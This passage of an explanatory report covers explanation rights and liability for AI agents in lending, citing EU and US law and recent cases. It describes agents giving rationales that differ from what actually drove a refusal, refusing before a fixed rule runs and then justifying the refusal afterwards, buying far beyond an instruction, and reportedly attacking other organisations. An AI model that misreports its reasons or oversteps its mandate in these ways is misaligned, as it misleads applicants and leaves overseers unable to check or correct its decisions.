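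The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the view that it will therefore remain secondary to the GDPR right and may have limited practical effect. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, reads Article 86 more ambitiously and argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC's is the better reading for agents, because an applicant who receives a false reason will collect evidence against the wrong point.

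It is unclear how far Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the consolidated *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Before the Omnibus, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then, and could also cite the exemption for existing systems. A rejected applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other chapters by name but not this one. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

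American law is more specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of reasons or say how to get one. The statement must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

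The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, published guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. It said a lender cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not following them, or tick an inaccurate reason on a standard form because it is the closest one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that these two are still in force before citing them. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if the guidance has been withdrawn.

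### A refused loan

Suppose an applicant earns €2,900 a month, pays €960 on existing debts and asks for a loan that would cost another €290 a month. The lender's agent refuses the application. All the figures in this example are invented. The lender has to write a truthful letter, and it might have three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it contains | Could it support a true statement of reasons? |
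|---|---|---|
| Generated rationale | "The applicant's income is too low for this loan." | Not by itself, because the agent may have refused for another reason |
| Action log | The agent opened two payslips and a credit record, then refused at 14:06 | No, because it shows what the agent received but not what mattered |
| Decision rule outside the agent | Refuse if debt payments would exceed 40% of income | Yes, if the rule alone decides and the figures are correct |

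The lender can test the agent's explanation by rerunning the application with changes. Suppose the explanation is that the applicant's income was too low. The agent refuses the original application in 96 of 100 runs, and in 91 of 100 when the income is €500 higher. With the original income but without a late payment from three years ago, it refuses in only 12. The late payment evidently mattered far more than the income, so a letter based on the explanation would probably be false. The applicant might look for extra work when disputing the late payment would have been more useful.

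Testing with changed inputs could support a better letter, but not a fully reliable one, because it cannot establish what caused a single decision. It also takes time, and Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision on a completed application.

The log can show that the agent opened the credit file before refusing, but not whether it refused because of the late payment, the debts or something else in the file. It can still rule out some reasons. If the agent never retrieved the applicant's employment history, a letter that cites short employment is probably wrong.

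When a fixed rule decides the application, the agent only reads the documents and fills in three numbers. An ordinary program adds the payments and divides by the income: (960 + 290) / 2,900 = 43.1%. The limit is 40%, so the program rejects the application. The lender can truthfully write that the applicant's debt payments would be 43% of income and that its limit is 40%. It can also tell the applicant that the loan would have passed with an income of €3,125, or with existing payments €90 lower. That is the kind of explanation the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

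The rule's result still depends on what the agent read. If it overlooked €400 a month from a second job, the true income is €3,300 and the ratio is 37.9%, so the program should have approved the loan. The letter would then correctly state the reason for a mistaken refusal. An applicant who sees €2,900 can spot the error, but the lender needs the log as well as the rule to find which payslip the agent missed.

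The rule also has to make the decision. The agent's reasons matter again if it can reject an application before the rule runs, choose which of several rules to apply, or refuse first and then look for a rule to justify the refusal. An auditor can check for this by running the rule on a sample of stored applications and looking for refusals that the rule does not produce.

### Who answers for a failure

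An agent cannot pay damages, so a court has to decide which person or company is responsible. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that American agency law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. A company therefore cannot easily argue that its agent acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal rejected a similar argument and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

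The user of an AI system is not always the only one responsible for what it does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue the theory that the vendor of an AI hiring tool could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. After OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, a non-profit group and Florida's attorney general each recently sued the company. The attorney general also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

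Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. Negligence claims avoid this problem because they depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, directors have a duty of oversight that goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* decision. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system of reporting and control, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Directors are at greater risk if agents move money and no report on the agents' failures ever reaches the board, or if the board ignores reports of repeated unapproved payments. An agent's payment that nobody can explain is not a breach of the duty by itself. The evidence in an oversight case would be minutes and reports, so the agent's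 chain of thought would matter little.

Individual managers can have the same problem. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion piece by a manager at the automation vendor UiPath, warns that a senior manager in a UK financial firm may remain responsible for an outcome without the evidence to understand it. UiPath sells software for tracking such workflows, but the point is sound. A manager who will be responsible for an agent should insist on adequate records before it starts work.

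**Provider contracts.** Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. Such a clause divides the cost between the provider and the deployer. It does not normally bind outsiders, so a supplier whose systems the agent damaged can still sue either company. But a deployer that loses such a suit may be unable to recover the money from the provider.

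*The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives an example of such a dispute. A customer tells an agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each, and the agent buys one chair 1,000 times, which costs $100,000 instead of $1,000. The customer might claim that the provider was grossly negligent, in order to recover more than the contract's cap on damages.

Mayer Brown expects disputes over harm to third parties to depend on the contract, the model's design and training, the safeguards, the customer's modifications and the prompts. The provider holds much of the evidence on these points, so a deployer that accepts responsibility for an agent's mistakes should at least get the right to see it.

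On 1 October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act**, a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

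The wording on operators is a problem for opaque agents because, as MeriTalk describes it, the agent acts recklessly, and a court might then have to ask what the agent knew about the risk. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead said users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version would be much easier to apply because a court could look at the permissions the company granted, the warnings it received and the safeguards it used.

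The bill is not law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced it, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Its prospects are doubtful. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover a wrongly refused loan or a mistaken payment. It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a July bill that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

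Hawley argues that developers would train agents more carefully if they had to pay for the damage. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology, and the White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected at the September hearing that companies could stop feeling "morally bound" by these commitments. Agency, contract and negligence law already apply to a deployer's agents, so the dispute affects deployers less than it may seem to.

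### Whether to bar opaque agents from some decisions

The EU's GDPR lets a company fully automate a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if this is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Some critics would go further and bar models that nobody can explain from high-stakes decisions.

The main reason for requiring explanations, according to BEUC, is that consumers who do not know why a company refused them credit or insurance cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a ban on opaque models would often have little downside, because models that people can read directly are frequently just as accurate on structured data such as credit records. If she is right about lending, a lender gains little from letting an opaque agent decide.

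The opposing view is that results matter more than explanations. The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine in the same year, pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, before anyone understood how. People are also a poor standard of comparison, since they often misreport the causes of their own choices. A rule that bars a well-tested agent could leave applicants with a loan officer who gives more convincing explanations but makes more mistakes.

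The Omnibus makes it somewhat easier to compare an agent's results across ethnic groups in the EU. The amended Act allows deployers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Proof of performance is weaker in lending than in medicine, however. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 21 of those 700 fail to repay, a default rate of 3%. The lender never learns how many of the other 300 would have repaid, so it has no direct evidence about the people most likely to complain. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but this costs money. Even very good average performance does not help an applicant whom the agent refused by mistake.

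The argument for accepting opaque agents is strongest for tasks like matching invoices with orders, where someone can later establish the right answer and nobody has a legal right to reasons. For loans, the lender can use the agent to read documents, then decide refusals by a published rule. Hiring is harder because employers can't judge a letter of application by a simple rule. An employer that has to give reasons could let the agent collect relevant facts from the letters and have a person decide, but that person should record their reasons before seeing any recommendation from the agent.
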